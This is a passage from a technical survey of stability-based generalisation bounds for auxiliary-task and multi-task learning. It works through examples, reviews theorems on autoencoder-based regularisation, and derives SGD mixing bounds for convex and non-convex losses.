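| exact parameters | SGD with rounding to the nearest grid point | $T/n$ for one parameter, $T^2/n$ for more (first epoch) | Lipschitz loss, also convex and smooth for one parameter; exact gradients |
| no momentum | on-average model stability | $\bar d$ larger by up to $(1-\theta)^{-3/2}$ | convex and smooth loss; very small steps |
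| steps of order $1/t$ for non-convex losses | stability of the weights' direction | $T^{m/(m+1)}/n$ with steps of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ | homogeneous network with $H = 3$; noisy labels; few epochs |

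## Can an auxiliary loss act as a regulariser?

An auxiliary loss can act like a penalty term if it adds curvature in directions where the end-task data barely determine the parameters. But the auxiliary task may also bias those parameters towards the wrong values. The first stability results for shared learning concern exact minimisers of a combined loss, not SGD. As with the kernel methods earlier, replacing an example moves the minimiser by at most the change in slope divided by the curvature.

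### Two parameters and one rare example

Suppose a linear model predicts $\langle w, x \rangle$ with two parameters, and the loss is half the squared error. The end task has 100 training examples, of which 99 have the input (1, 0) and one has the input (0, 1). The average training loss has a curvature of 0.99 along $w_1$ but 0.01 along $w_2$. At the minimum, $w_2$ equals the label of the rare example, so changing that label from 0 to 1 moves $w_2$ by 1.

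Now add an auxiliary task with plenty of data, all with the input (0, 1) and with an average label of $v$. Giving it weight $b$ adds the following to the objective, apart from a constant:

$$\frac{b}{2}(w_2 - v)^2 .$$

The curvature along $w_2$ rises to $0.01 + b$. If $y$ is the label of the rare example, the new minimiser is

$$w_2 = \frac{0.01\, y + b\, v}{0.01 + b},$$

which is $0.1y + 0.9v$ for $b = 0.09$. Changing the label from 0 to 1 changes the slope by 0.01, as before, but the curvature is now 0.1, so $w_2$ moves by only 0.1. The other parameter gains nothing. Changing the label of a common example by 1 moves $w_1$ by about 0.01 with or without the auxiliary task.

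To see the cost, let the rare labels equal a true value plus noise of variance 1, and let $v$ differ from the true value by $s$. The minimiser is then off by $0.9s$ on average. These are the expected losses on inputs of the rare kind:

| | Training loss | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| no auxiliary task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b = 0.09$, $s = 0$ | 0.405 | 0.1 | 0.505 |
| $b = 0.09$, $s = 1$ | 0.81 | 0.1 | 0.91 |
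| $b = 0.09$, $s = 2$ | 2.025 | 0.1 | 2.125 |

The auxiliary task cuts the gap between training and test loss tenfold, no matter how wrong the task is, because its bias raises both losses equally. The test loss itself improves only if $s$ is below about 1.1. Rare inputs make up one per cent of the data, so their effect on the overall gap is a hundredth of that shown in the table. Their effect on ε is not reduced, because ε is measured at the worst test point.

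The weight that minimises the expected test loss is $1/(ns^2)$, where $n$ is the number of end-task examples. For $n = 100$, this is 0.09 when $s = 1/3$ and 0.0025 when $s = 2$. The weight also falls as $n$ grows, because more end-task data determine $w_2$ better while the error in the auxiliary task stays the same.

A plain norm penalty on $w_2$ is the special case $v = 0$, so at equal strength the auxiliary task does better than the penalty exactly when the task's optimum is closer to the true value than zero is. The usual penalty also acts on $w_1$, which the data already determine well. With $b = 0.09$, it would needlessly shrink $w_1$ by about 8 per cent.

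### Other tasks as penalties

Zhang (2015), in *Multi-Task Learning and Algorithmic Stability*, extended uniform stability to $m$ tasks with $n_0$ examples each. Multi-task uniform stability, τ, is the largest possible sum of the changes in loss on one test example per task when one training example is deleted from every task at once. With a single task, this is the deletion version of uniform stability.

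Since $m$ examples change together, McDiarmid's inequality does not apply directly. Zhang proves a generalised version for functions whose value changes by a bounded amount when any $q$ of their arguments change. One can also get the tail bound needed here from the ordinary inequality, by treating the first examples of all tasks as one block, the second examples as another, and so on. For losses between 0 and $M$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

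$$\text{total risk} \le \text{total training loss} + 2\tau + (4 n_0 \tau + mM)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n_0}} .$$

Zhang applies this to linear models with weight vectors $w_1, \dots, w_m$, the columns of a matrix $W$. The objective is the sum of the tasks' training losses plus a penalty $\operatorname{tr}(W \Omega^{-1} W^\top)$, in which the matrix Ω describes how the tasks are related. If inputs have norm at most κ and the loss has slope at most σ in the prediction, then

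$$\tau \le \frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Omega)\, m\, \sigma^2 \kappa^2}{2 n_0},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}(\Omega)$ is the largest eigenvalue of Ω. Training each task separately with a penalty $\lVert w_i \rVert^2/\mu_i$ gives the same expression with the average of the $\mu_i$ in place of $\lambda_{\max}(\Omega)$. Zhang concludes that joint training is likely to generalise better if the eigenvalue is smaller than this average.

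Similarity between tasks does not help meet this criterion. The largest eigenvalue of Ω is never below the average of its diagonal entries, so the joint bound can be smaller than the separate one only if the joint penalty is stronger overall. For two tasks, if Ω has ones on the diagonal and a correlation of 0.8, its largest eigenvalue is 1.8, and the joint bound is 1.8 times the separate one. The penalty increases more when the two weight vectors move apart than when they move together, and the worst replacement pushes both in the same direction.

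Zhang also considers the trace norm, the sum of the singular values of $W$, which favours solutions where the tasks share a few directions. This penalty alone is not strongly convex, and the bound on τ does not go to zero as $n_0$ grows. Adding the squared entries of $W$ to the penalty restores the guarantee.

A bound on the total is of little use for auxiliary learning, because the total can improve while the end task gets worse. Liu, Tao and colleagues, in *Algorithm-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-Task Learning* (2017), bound the gap of a single task instead. In their model, the predictor for task $t$ is $w_t + \theta$, where all tasks share $\theta$, and training minimises the average of the tasks' training losses. They replace one of the end task's $n_e$ examples and ask how far $\theta$ can move.

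Their main assumption is that inputs from the other tasks can stand in for those of the end task. Every end-task input $x$ must be a combination $\sum_k \alpha_k b_k$ of a fixed set of inputs $b_k$ from the other tasks, with $\sum_k \alpha_k^2 \le r^2$. The loss must be $c$-strongly convex in the prediction, with slope at most σ. Then

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2 \sigma^2 r^2\, n_{\max}}{c\, n_e},$$

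where $n_{\max}$ is the largest sample size among the other tasks. The other tasks' losses curve upwards along each $b_k$, so they resist any change in θ that would alter the predictions there. Since the $b_k$ generate every end-task input, they also resist changes in the end-task predictions.

The two-parameter example does not satisfy the assumption, because no multiple of (0, 1) equals (1, 0). It is still stable because the end-task data supply the missing curvature. Liu and colleagues' proof uses only the curvature from the other tasks.

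More auxiliary data need not make training less stable, despite the factor $n_{\max}$. This factor arises because each auxiliary example has a weight of $1/n_{\max}$ in its task's average, while the set of $b_k$ stays fixed. If the set also grows, so that $k$ similar inputs replace one, each coefficient falls by a factor of $k$, and so does the sum of their squares. The product $r^2 n_{\max}$ then stays about the same as the auxiliary sample grows, so the extra data neither hurt nor help stability.

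Liu and colleagues point out that their proof does not use the labels of the other tasks. Replacing the auxiliary losses with a penalty on the squares $\langle \theta, b_k \rangle^2$ would give the same bound. An auxiliary task with randomly assigned labels would therefore have the same guarantee as a closely related one. This matches the table above, where the gap was 0.1 for every value of $s$.

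The argument also assumes that $w_e$, the end task's own part of the predictor, is fixed. Liu and colleagues extend it to the whole predictor by setting $w_e = 0$, so that nothing is specific to the end task. If $w_e$ were free and unpenalised, it could undo any change in θ, and the end task would fit its own data as if it were trained alone.

The other restriction is that the $1/n_e$ rate Liu and colleagues give for their generalisation bound applies only to the stability term, and hence to the expected gap. Their high-probability bound also has a term of order $1/\sqrt{n_e}$ with a large constant. If every constant is 1, $n_e$ = 10,000 and $n_{\max}$ = 100, the bound on ε is 0.02, but the high-probability bound at δ = 0.05 is about 4.9.

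### Reconstruction as the auxiliary task

An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White (2018) add label prediction. In the linear case, a matrix $F$ maps an input $x$ to the code $Fx$. A second matrix maps the code to a predicted label, and a third maps it to a reconstruction of $x$. Prediction is the end task and reconstruction is the auxiliary task.

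Both tasks use the same examples, so $n_{\max} = n_e$ in Liu and colleagues' bound. The sample sizes cancel, and for a fixed set of $b_k$ the bound does not shrink as the amount of data grows. Le and colleagues recover a rate of $1/n$ by making a further assumption about reconstruction errors. They also require every change in $F$ that affects the prediction to affect the reconstruction. This is reasonable when the label has few dimensions and the input has many, because the reconstruction then retains more of the code than the prediction does.

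Jarrett and van der Schaar (2020), in *Target-Embedding Autoencoders for Supervised Representation Learning*, study the opposite case, in which the target has many dimensions. An example is a forecast of dozens of medical variables over several years. Reconstructing the input is then less obviously useful, since the difficulty lies in getting from a short code to a long target. Their model therefore reconstructs the target $y$. It has three matrices:

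- $W_u$ predicts a code from the input $x$.
- $W_e$ computes a code from the true target $y$.
- Θ turns either code into a target.

The end-task loss $\ell_p$ compares $\Theta W_u x$ with $y$, and the reconstruction loss $\ell_r$ compares $\Theta W_e y$ with $y$. New examples come without targets, so only $W_u$ and $\Theta$ are used after training.

Let $\Theta_*$ minimise the combined loss on $N$ examples, and let $\Theta'_*$ minimise it after one example has changed. Jarrett and van der Schaar prove that for every test point $(x, y)$

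$$\lvert \ell_p(\Theta'_* W_u x, y) - \ell_p(\Theta_* W_u x, y) \rvert \le \frac{2aM}{cN}\; \sigma_p r_\alpha\, \big( \sigma_p r_\alpha + \sigma_r r_\beta \big) .$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $N$ | number of training examples |
| $M$ | number of representative targets $b_1, \dots, b_M$, chosen from the training targets (not the largest loss, as earlier) |
| $\sigma_p$, $\sigma_r$ | largest slopes of $\ell_p$ and $\ell_r$ in the predicted target |
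| $c$ | strong convexity of $\ell_r$ in the predicted target |
| $r_\alpha$, $r_\beta$ | limits on the coefficients that build the codes $W_u x$ and $W_e y$ from the representative codes |
| $a$ | how much more strongly the reconstruction loss can curve on the representative targets than on the training set |

When $r_\alpha = r_\beta$, the bound has the same form as Le and colleagues' bound for reconstructed inputs, although their $\sigma_p$ is a slightly different quantity.

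The proof makes two assumptions. The first is that every code, whether it comes from an input or a target, is a combination $\sum_m \alpha_m W_e b_m$ of the codes of a few representative points, with $\sum_m \alpha_m^2$ at most $r_\alpha^2$ for input codes and $r_\beta^2$ for target codes. The full version allows a small error. The second is that the reconstruction loss on the representative points behaves like the loss on the training set. For squared error, this means that when Θ changes from $\Theta_*$ to $\Theta'_*$, the mean squared change in the representative reconstructions is at most $a$ times the corresponding mean over the training set without the replaced example.

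The proof measures the change in Θ by its effect on the representative codes:

$$D^2 = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert (\Theta'_* - \Theta_*) W_e b_m \rVert^2 .$$

1. By the first assumption and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the end-task loss at any test point changes by at most $\sigma_p r_\alpha D$.

2. Strong convexity turns a change in the reconstructions into a change in the slope of the loss. Let $G$ be the growth of the two combined losses away from their minimisers: the old loss at $\Theta'_*$ minus its minimum, plus the new loss at $\Theta_*$ minus its minimum. With the second assumption, $D^2 \le aMG/c$.

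3. The two combined losses differ in only one of $N$ examples, so everything else cancels in $G$. The remaining terms add up to at most $2(\sigma_p r_\alpha + \sigma_r r_\beta) D/N$.

4. Combining the last two steps and dividing by $D$ gives $D \le 2(\sigma_p r_\alpha + \sigma_r r_\beta)aM/(cN)$. Multiplying by $\sigma_p r_\alpha$ gives the theorem.

For squared error with all errors below 1, $c = 2$ and both slopes are at most 2. With $r_\alpha = r_\beta = a = 1$, ten representative points and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.008.

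### When a few points cannot stand in for the rest

The first assumption can be restrictive because, although any set of codes that spans the code space can generate every other code, the coefficients may be large. If the representative codes are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), building the code (0, 1) takes coefficients of −10 and 10, so $r_\alpha^2$ must be at least 200. Representative codes that nearly line up therefore make the bound too loose to be useful. So do inputs with unusually large codes, because uniform stability covers every possible test point.

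The second assumption fails when some direction in code space is rare. Suppose only one training target has a code with a component in a certain direction. The representative targets must include it to span the space. If it is also the example that changes, the loss on the remaining examples has no curvature in that direction, and no finite $a$ satisfies the assumption. The rare example in the two-parameter problem caused the same difficulty, but there the auxiliary task had its own data covering the rare direction. Reconstruction uses the same examples as the end task, so a direction that is rare for one may be rare for the other.

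A norm penalty does not have this weakness. Its curvature is the same in every direction and does not depend on the data, so Bousquet and Elisseeff needed no such assumptions for kernel methods. Both approaches give a bound of order $1/N$. Jarrett and van der Schaar stress that theirs needs no explicit penalty and so avoids its pull towards zero. But neither their theorem nor Le and colleagues' shows that reconstruction is more stable than a penalty or introduces less bias.

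Both theorems also cover only part of training. Jarrett and van der Schaar compare two values of Θ with the same $W_u$ and $W_e$, and Le and colleagues compare two values of $F$ with the same output matrices. In real training, replacing an example would change these matrices too. The combined loss is not convex in all the parameters jointly, so the argument does not extend to the whole network.

### Reconstructing inputs in practice

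Le and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they had a reconstruction loss. They chose the settings for each network by cross-validation and averaged the accuracy over 20 random splits into training and test data. On MNIST, reconstruction raised test accuracy by 0.7 to 2 percentage points, depending on the type of network. The gains were largest on Deterding, a set of 990 recorded vowels in 11 classes, where a ReLU network improved from 72.29 to 85.47 per cent and a linear network on top of a Gaussian kernel improved from 74.85 to 92.52 per cent.

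Le and colleagues also report training accuracy, which makes it possible to split the Deterding gains into two parts, in percentage points:

| Network | Gain in test accuracy | Due to higher training accuracy | Due to a smaller difference between training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 2.48 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| sigmoid | 3.67 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| ReLU | 13.18 | 11.46 | 1.72 |
| Gaussian kernel | 17.67 | 10.78 | 6.89 |

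In three of the four cases, most of the gain came from a better fit to the training data, which the stability theorem cannot explain. With exact minimisation, adding a loss term cannot lower the end-task training loss, because the minimiser without the term already has the lowest possible value. The better fit may partly reflect the difference between accuracy and loss, or different settings chosen by cross-validation for the two networks, but reconstruction probably also made the networks easier to optimise.

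A deeper network with two convolutional layers, trained on colour images from CIFAR-10, behaved similarly. Adding the reconstruction loss improved training and test accuracy, and Le and colleagues suggest that it led the optimiser to a different and better solution. Of the weightings they tried, the best gave the prediction loss a hundredth of the weight of the reconstruction loss, but performance was much worse with no weight on prediction at all. Adding an $\ell_2$ penalty (on the squared norm of the network's weights) did not help, while dropout raised the accuracy of every variant by about three points.

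Le and colleagues state in their abstract that reconstruction "never harms performance", which is slightly too strong. On SUSY, a particle-physics dataset, the kernel network scored 77.38 per cent without reconstruction and 77.27 per cent with it. On greyscale CIFAR-10, reconstruction lowered the accuracy of ReLU networks with few hidden units and helped only once the hidden layer was about half as large as the input. A small hidden layer that has to encode the whole image has less capacity for the features that distinguish the classes.

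One NIPS reviewer of *Supervised autoencoders* (2018) noted that the main theorem concerns the number of examples, but no experiment varied that number. The same reviewer suspected that reconstruction could introduce more bias than an $\ell_2$ penalty under some mild conditions. Another reviewer asked for comparisons with more regularisers.

### Reconstructing targets in practice

Jarrett and van der Schaar did vary the amount of data. They forecast the course of disease in three groups of patients and repeated each experiment with ten random splits. Their linear models used the UK Cystic Fibrosis registry, which covers over 10,000 patients. The models took up to three years of a patient's history and predicted which of 11 infections and 23 other conditions the patient would have in each of the next four years. The scores below are areas under the precision–recall curve for infections, where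 1 is perfect.

| Linear model | Score |
|---|---|
| direct prediction | 0.322 |
| with an $\ell_2$ penalty | 0.347 |
| with a penalty, reconstructing inputs | 0.351 |
| with a penalty, reconstructing targets | 0.450 |
| with a penalty, reconstructing both | 0.414 |

Reconstructing targets helped far more than the norm penalty did, and it helped about as much without the penalty, scoring 0.441. With a penalty ten times the best strength, the scores were 0.305 without target reconstruction and 0.408 with it. Jarrett and van der Schaar conclude that the two forms of regularisation introduce different biases and work well together. This holds only if the penalty is not too strong, since both scores fell below 0.19 at a hundred times the best strength.

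The results for small samples fit the stability explanation well. With 5 per cent of the training data, the model that reconstructed targets scored 0.327, not far below the 0.347 that the penalised model reached with all the data. With 20 per cent, it scored 0.413. Its results also varied less between splits. For forecasts one year ahead, the reported spread was 0.016, compared with 0.101 for the penalised model. One would expect a more stable procedure to vary less, though a new split changes many training examples at once and also changes the test set.

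Part of the gain came from the order of training. The full method first trains the autoencoder, then trains $W_u$ to predict its codes, and only then trains on the two losses combined. The theorem covers only the combined loss. On the cystic fibrosis data, a linear model that skipped the first two stages still scored 0.431, and one that skipped the final stage scored 0.402.

With recurrent networks, the early stages mattered more. When forecasting brain measurements and other biomarkers for 1,700 people in an Alzheimer's study, the penalised network had a mean squared error of 0.096. The full method reduced this to 0.063, but joint training alone was no better than the penalised network, at 0.106. On intensive-care records, the full method raised the precision–recall score from 0.143 to 0.239 but hardly changed the squared error for continuous measurements.

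The balance between the two losses also mattered. In the linear model with joint training only, the infection score rose from 0.347 with no weight on reconstruction to 0.431 with equal weights. It fell to 0.318 with 99 per cent of the weight on reconstruction, and to the level of random guessing with 100 per cent.

Jarrett and van der Schaar also constructed a case where reconstructing targets does harm. Of 50 target variables, 10 depend on the input and 40 depend on hidden factors unrelated to it. The autoencoder's code holds only 10 numbers, and much of the code is used to represent the 40 unpredictable variables because they make up most of the reconstruction loss. Direct prediction got the 10 predictable variables exactly right. With target reconstruction, the mean squared error on those variables was 0.087, or 0.125 when reconstruction had 90 per cent of the weight.

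## How does mixing in auxiliary gradient steps change the bound for the end task?

Mixing in auxiliary steps can lower the bound on ε in three ways. SGD uses each end-task example less often, the auxiliary steps may push two nearby models apart more slowly than end-task steps would, and a sufficiently curved auxiliary loss pulls the models back together. Only the added curvature can lower the bound for a given amount of end-task training, but Dery and colleagues' theorem includes only the first two effects.

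### Choosing a task at each step

The end task has $n_e$ training examples and the auxiliary task has $n_a$. As in the first section, SGD takes each step on the end task with probability $\lambda_e$ and on the auxiliary task with probability $\lambda_a = 1 - \lambda_e$. It draws the example uniformly at random from the chosen task's data.

Only stability for the end task matters here, so the two neighbouring datasets differ in one end-task example and share all the auxiliary data. The two runs share every random choice, including the choice of task. At any given step, SGD draws the replaced example with probability

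$$p = \frac{\lambda_e}{n_e}.$$

With 10,000 end-task examples and equal sampling weights, $p$ is 0.00005. Over 100,000 steps, SGD uses the replaced example five times on average, compared with ten when it trains on the end task alone.

### Convex losses

Dery and colleagues treat only non-convex losses, but the convex case follows from the single-task growth recursion in a few lines. Suppose both losses are convex, with smoothness $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$, and no step size exceeds $2/\beta_e$ or $2/\beta_a$. A step on a shared example of either task then never increases the distance $d_t$ between the runs. A step on the replaced example adds at most $2\alpha_t L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the end-task loss. Averaging over the draw gives

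$$\mathbb{E}\, d_{t+1} \le \mathbb{E}\, d_t + 2 p\, \alpha_t L ,$$

and summing over the steps and multiplying by $L$ gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2 \lambda_e}{n_e} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t .$$

The auxiliary loss needs no Lipschitz constant, because the two runs never take steps on different auxiliary examples.

The bound is $\lambda_e$ times the single-task bound for the same number of steps. But $\lambda_e \sum_t \alpha_t$ is also the expected total of the end-task step sizes, and training on the end task alone with that total has exactly the same bound. In the running example, with $L = 1$, $n_e$ = 10,000 and a constant step size of 0.01:

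| Training | Steps | Expected end-task steps | Bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| end task alone | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |
| half auxiliary | 100,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| end task alone | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0.1 |
| half auxiliary | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0.2 |

Mixing therefore adds no stability of its own. Stopping early would have the same effect on the bound and take less computation. A better proof could not show a benefit for every convex auxiliary loss, because when the auxiliary loss is flat, its steps do nothing and the worst case for a single task still applies.

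The order of the steps does not affect the bound either. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) study SGD that trains on one task after another. For convex, smooth and Lipschitz losses, they bound the stability for each task by $2L^2/n$ times the sum of the step sizes on that task. Training on other tasks before or afterwards does not change this bound. In the convex case, pretraining followed by fine-tuning therefore has the same stability bound as random mixing with the same total of end-task step sizes.

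### A strongly convex auxiliary loss

Now suppose that every auxiliary example has an $m$-strongly convex loss, while the end-task loss is still only convex. A step on an auxiliary example multiplies the distance between the runs by at most $1 - \alpha_t m$, provided $\alpha_t \le 2/(\beta_a + m)$. End-task steps still need $\alpha_t \le 2/\beta_e$. The recursion becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\, d_{t+1} \le (1 - \lambda_a \alpha_t m)\, \mathbb{E}\, d_t + \frac{2\lambda_e \alpha_t L}{n_e} .$$

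As in the single-task case, the step size cancels, and the expected distance never exceeds $2L\lambda_e/(\lambda_a m n_e)$, even if the step size varies. Hence

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2 \lambda_e}{\lambda_a\, m\, n_e},$$

however long training runs.

With $m = 0.1$ and equal sampling weights, the bound is 0.002 in the running example. The convex bound exceeds this after 2,000 steps and is fifty times larger after 100,000. Sampling the end task nine times out of ten raises the 0.002 bound to 0.018.

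The end-task loss must be $L$-Lipschitz at every point training can reach. The logistic loss of a linear model with bounded inputs is Lipschitz everywhere, so it needs no bounded domain. A squared error needs the same projection onto a bounded convex set as before, and $L$ is then the largest norm of the end-task gradient on that set. If the auxiliary loss must also be $L$-Lipschitz, the set can be at most $2L/m$ across, because the gradient of an $m$-strongly convex loss changes by at least $m$ times the distance moved.

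Hardt and colleagues choose such a set for a norm penalty by noting that the minimiser cannot lie too far from the origin, and the same reasoning works here. Let $v$ minimise the average auxiliary loss, and suppose the average end-task loss at $v$ is at most 1. Moving from $v$ to the minimum of the combined loss can lower the end-task part by at most $\lambda_e$, so it can raise the auxiliary part by at most the same amount. The minimum therefore lies within $\sqrt{2\lambda_e/(\lambda_a m)}$ of $v$. With $m = 0.1$ and equal weights this distance is about 4.5, so projecting onto a ball of that radius around $v$ does not exclude the minimum.

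Strong convexity for every single example is a lot to ask. The squared error of a linear model, for instance, curves only along the example's own input. It is enough for the average loss over the auxiliary sample to be $m$-strongly convex, as long as each example's loss is convex and $\alpha_t \le 1/\beta_a$. By co-coercivity, a step $G$ on an auxiliary example $z$ satisfies

$$\lVert G(u) - G(v) \rVert^2 \le \lVert u - v \rVert^2 - \alpha_t \langle \nabla f_a(u; z) - \nabla f_a(v; z),\, u - v \rangle$$

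for any two parameter vectors $u$ and $v$. Averaged over $z$, the inner product is at least $m\lVert u - v \rVert^2$. The squared distance therefore shrinks by a factor of at least $1 - \alpha_t m$ on average, and the expected distance by at least $1 - \alpha_t m/2$. This weaker contraction doubles the bound on ε.

The curvature can also come from the end task itself. Zhang and colleagues study linear models on a single task, with inputs of norm at most $R$ that are well spread in every direction they span. Let $\xi$ measure this spread (roughly, the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix). Let $L$ bound the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and let the loss's curvature with respect to the prediction be at least $\gamma$. They bound the on-average stability by $16L^2R^2/(\xi\gamma n)$ for any length of training. They still need a norm penalty, though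 its strength can be as low as order $\gamma/n^4$. The step size can be at most proportional to the penalty, so SGD would hardly move with a penalty that weak.

If shared end-task steps contract as well, because the end-task loss is $m_e$-strongly convex, the mixed bound becomes

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{2L^2 \lambda_e}{(\lambda_e m_e + \lambda_a m)\, n_e} .$$

Setting $m = 0$ makes $\lambda_e$ cancel, which leaves the single-task bound $2L^2/(m_e n_e)$. In this case, using each example less often does not tighten the bound in the long run, because the steps that bring the runs closer together become rarer in the same proportion.

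Auxiliary curvature helps most where the end task has little of its own, as with the rare input in the two-parameter example of the last section. It has a price, though. At the minimum of the combined loss, the two weighted gradients cancel. The end-task gradient has norm at most $L$, and the auxiliary gradient grows by at least $m$ per unit of distance from $v$. So the end task can pull the minimum at most

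$$r = \frac{\lambda_e L}{\lambda_a m}$$

away from $v$, and the bound on ε for a convex end task is exactly $2Lr/n_e$. Halving the bound by adding curvature, or by sampling the auxiliary task more, also halves the distance over which the end task can correct the auxiliary task's mistakes. If $v$ is already close to a good solution for the end task, this costs little.

### The proof for non-convex losses

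Dery and colleagues assume that both losses lie between 0 and 1 and are $L$-Lipschitz, with smoothness $\beta_e$ and $\beta_a$, and that the step sizes never increase and satisfy $\alpha_t \le c/t$. They also assume that the gradients of the two tasks are never far apart:

$$\lVert \nabla f_a(w) - \nabla f_e(w) \rVert \le \Delta \quad \text{for all } w.$$

This measure of gradient dissimilarity comes from Ziquan Liu and colleagues, who used it in 2021 to bound the effect of pretraining on the end-task training error.

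The proof follows the same outline as the proof of Hardt and colleagues' single-task theorem. It adds two rules for how far a step on a shared example can push the runs apart.

The first rule averages the smoothness of the two tasks. An end-task step multiplies the distance by at most $1 + \alpha_t\beta_e$ and an auxiliary step by at most $1 + \alpha_t\beta_a$. On average, the factor is at most

$$1 + \alpha_t (\lambda_e \beta_e + \lambda_a \beta_a) .$$

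The second rule uses only the smoothness of the smoother task. Call its loss $f_*$, its smoothness $\beta_* = \min(\beta_e, \beta_a)$ and its sampling weight $\lambda_*$, and let $f_\circ$ be the loss of the other task. Steps on the smoother task expand the distance by at most $1 + \alpha_t\beta_*$, as before. For the other task, the proof inserts the gradient of $f_*$ and applies the triangle inequality:

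$$\lVert \nabla f_\circ(w') - \nabla f_\circ(w) \rVert \le \lVert \nabla f_\circ(w') - \nabla f_*(w') \rVert + \lVert \nabla f_*(w') \rVert + \lVert \nabla f_\circ(w) \rVert \le \Delta + 2L ,$$

although the Lipschitz property alone would bound the left-hand side by $2L$. On average, the new distance is then at most

$$(1 + \alpha_t \lambda_* \beta_*)\, d_t + \alpha_t (1 - \lambda_*)(\Delta + 2L) .$$

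The rougher task no longer multiplies the distance. In exchange, every step adds a fixed amount, whether or not the runs have already separated.

Both rules have the form $(1 + \alpha_t \bar\beta)\, d_t + \alpha_t \rho$, so a single calculation covers them:

| Rule | $\bar\beta$ | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| average smoothness | $\lambda_e\beta_e + \lambda_a\beta_a$ | 0 |
| smoother task only | $\lambda_*\beta_*$ | $(1 - \lambda_*)(\Delta + 2L)$ |

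The only change to the burn-in argument is that SGD now draws the replaced example within the first $t_0$ steps with probability at most $pt_0$. The burn-in term in the bound is therefore also at most $pt_0$, which is $\lambda_e$ times the single-task value.

If SGD has not drawn it by then, the runs are still identical at step $t_0$. Let $D_t$ be the expected distance in this case, so that $D_{t_0} = 0$. Including the steps on the replaced example, which add at most $2\alpha_t L$ with probability $p$,

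$$D_{t+1} \le \Big(1 + \frac{c\bar\beta}{t}\Big) D_t + \frac{c\,(2pL + \rho)}{t} .$$

With $q = c\bar\beta$, whatever step $t$ adds can grow by a factor of at most $(T/t)^q$ by the end of training. Summing these contributions gives

$$D_T \le \sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T} \frac{c\,(2pL + \rho)}{t} \Big(\frac{T}{t}\Big)^{q} \le \frac{2pL + \rho}{\bar\beta} \Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{q} .$$

Multiplying by $L$ and adding the burn-in term,

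$$\varepsilon \le p\, t_0 + \frac{L(2pL + \rho)}{\bar\beta} \Big(\frac{T}{t_0}\Big)^{q} .$$

The best compromise between the two terms is

$$t_0 = \Big[ cL \Big( 2L + \frac{\rho}{p} \Big) \Big]^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\, T^{\frac{q}{q+1}} .$$

At this value the second term is $1/q$ times the first, and the full bound is

$$\varepsilon \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{q}\Big) \big( 2pcL^2 + cL\rho \big)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\, (pT)^{\frac{q}{q+1}} .$$

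Dery and colleagues have $2pcL^2/(1-p)$ in place of $2pcL^2$, which makes no practical difference. The theorem holds for either pair of values for $\bar\beta$ and ρ, so one can use the pair that gives the smaller bound.

### The branch with average smoothness

With ρ = 0 the bound simplifies to

$$\varepsilon \le \Big(1 + \frac{1}{q}\Big) \frac{\lambda_e}{n_e}\, (2cL^2)^{\frac{1}{q+1}}\, T^{\frac{q}{q+1}}, \qquad q = c(\lambda_e\beta_e + \lambda_a\beta_a) .$$

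This is the single-task bound multiplied by $\lambda_e$, with the average smoothness in place of $\beta_e$ and $n_e$ in place of $n_e - 1$. Neither Δ nor the Lipschitz constant of the auxiliary loss appears in it.

For an end task with $\beta_e = 10$, $L = 1$, $n_e$ = 10,000 and step sizes of $0.1/t$, the single-task bound after 100,000 steps is 0.028. If half of these steps are taken on an equally smooth auxiliary task, the bound halves to 0.014. With a smoother auxiliary task, $\beta_a = 2$, it falls to 0.0037, but with $\beta_a = 50$ it rises to 0.25.

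These comparisons keep the schedule fixed, so the mixed runs also do half as much end-task training. Doubling the step sizes to $0.2/t$ compensates for this. The $s$-th end-task step then comes at about step $2s$ and has size $0.1/s$, as in training on the end task alone. The fair comparison is now with 50,000 steps on the end task alone, for which the bound is 0.020.

| Auxiliary smoothness | Mixed bound, steps $0.1/t$ | Mixed bound, steps $0.2/t$ |
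|---|---|---|
| $\beta_a = 0$ (flat or linear) | 0.0024 | 0.020 |
| $\beta_a = 2$ | 0.0037 | 0.032 |
| $\beta_a = 10$ | 0.014 | 0.12 |
| $\beta_a = 50$ | 0.25 | 0.99 |

In the last column, no auxiliary task improves on 0.020, and only a flat or linear one matches it. This holds more generally. Suppose single-task training uses steps of $c/t$, and mixed training uses $c/(\lambda_e t)$ to compensate for its rarer end-task steps. Then $q$ is $c\beta_e + c\beta_a\lambda_a/\lambda_e$, which is at least the single-task value $c\beta_e$. The rest of the formula is the same as for $\lambda_e T$ steps on the end task alone. Unless $q$ is very small, a larger $q$ means a larger bound. Steps on a smooth auxiliary task push the runs apart less than the end-task steps they replace, but more than taking no step.

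In their experiments, Dery and colleagues descend on the weighted sum $\lambda_e f_e + (1 - \lambda_e) f_a$ at every step instead of sampling one task at a time, citing evidence that joint training gives better results. If each such step uses one example from each task, it includes the replaced example with probability $1/n_e$ and gives its gradient weight $\lambda_e$. The product, $\lambda_e/n_e$, is the same as with sampling, so the bound for convex losses is also the same. For non-convex losses, the burn-in is no longer than in single-task training, and the factor $\lambda_e$ in front of the bound becomes $\lambda_e^{1/(q+1)}$. With $q = 1$ and $\lambda_e = 0.5$, the bound is 0.020 for joint training and 0.014 for sampling. With $q = 10$, halving the end task's weight would lower the joint-training bound by only 6 per cent.

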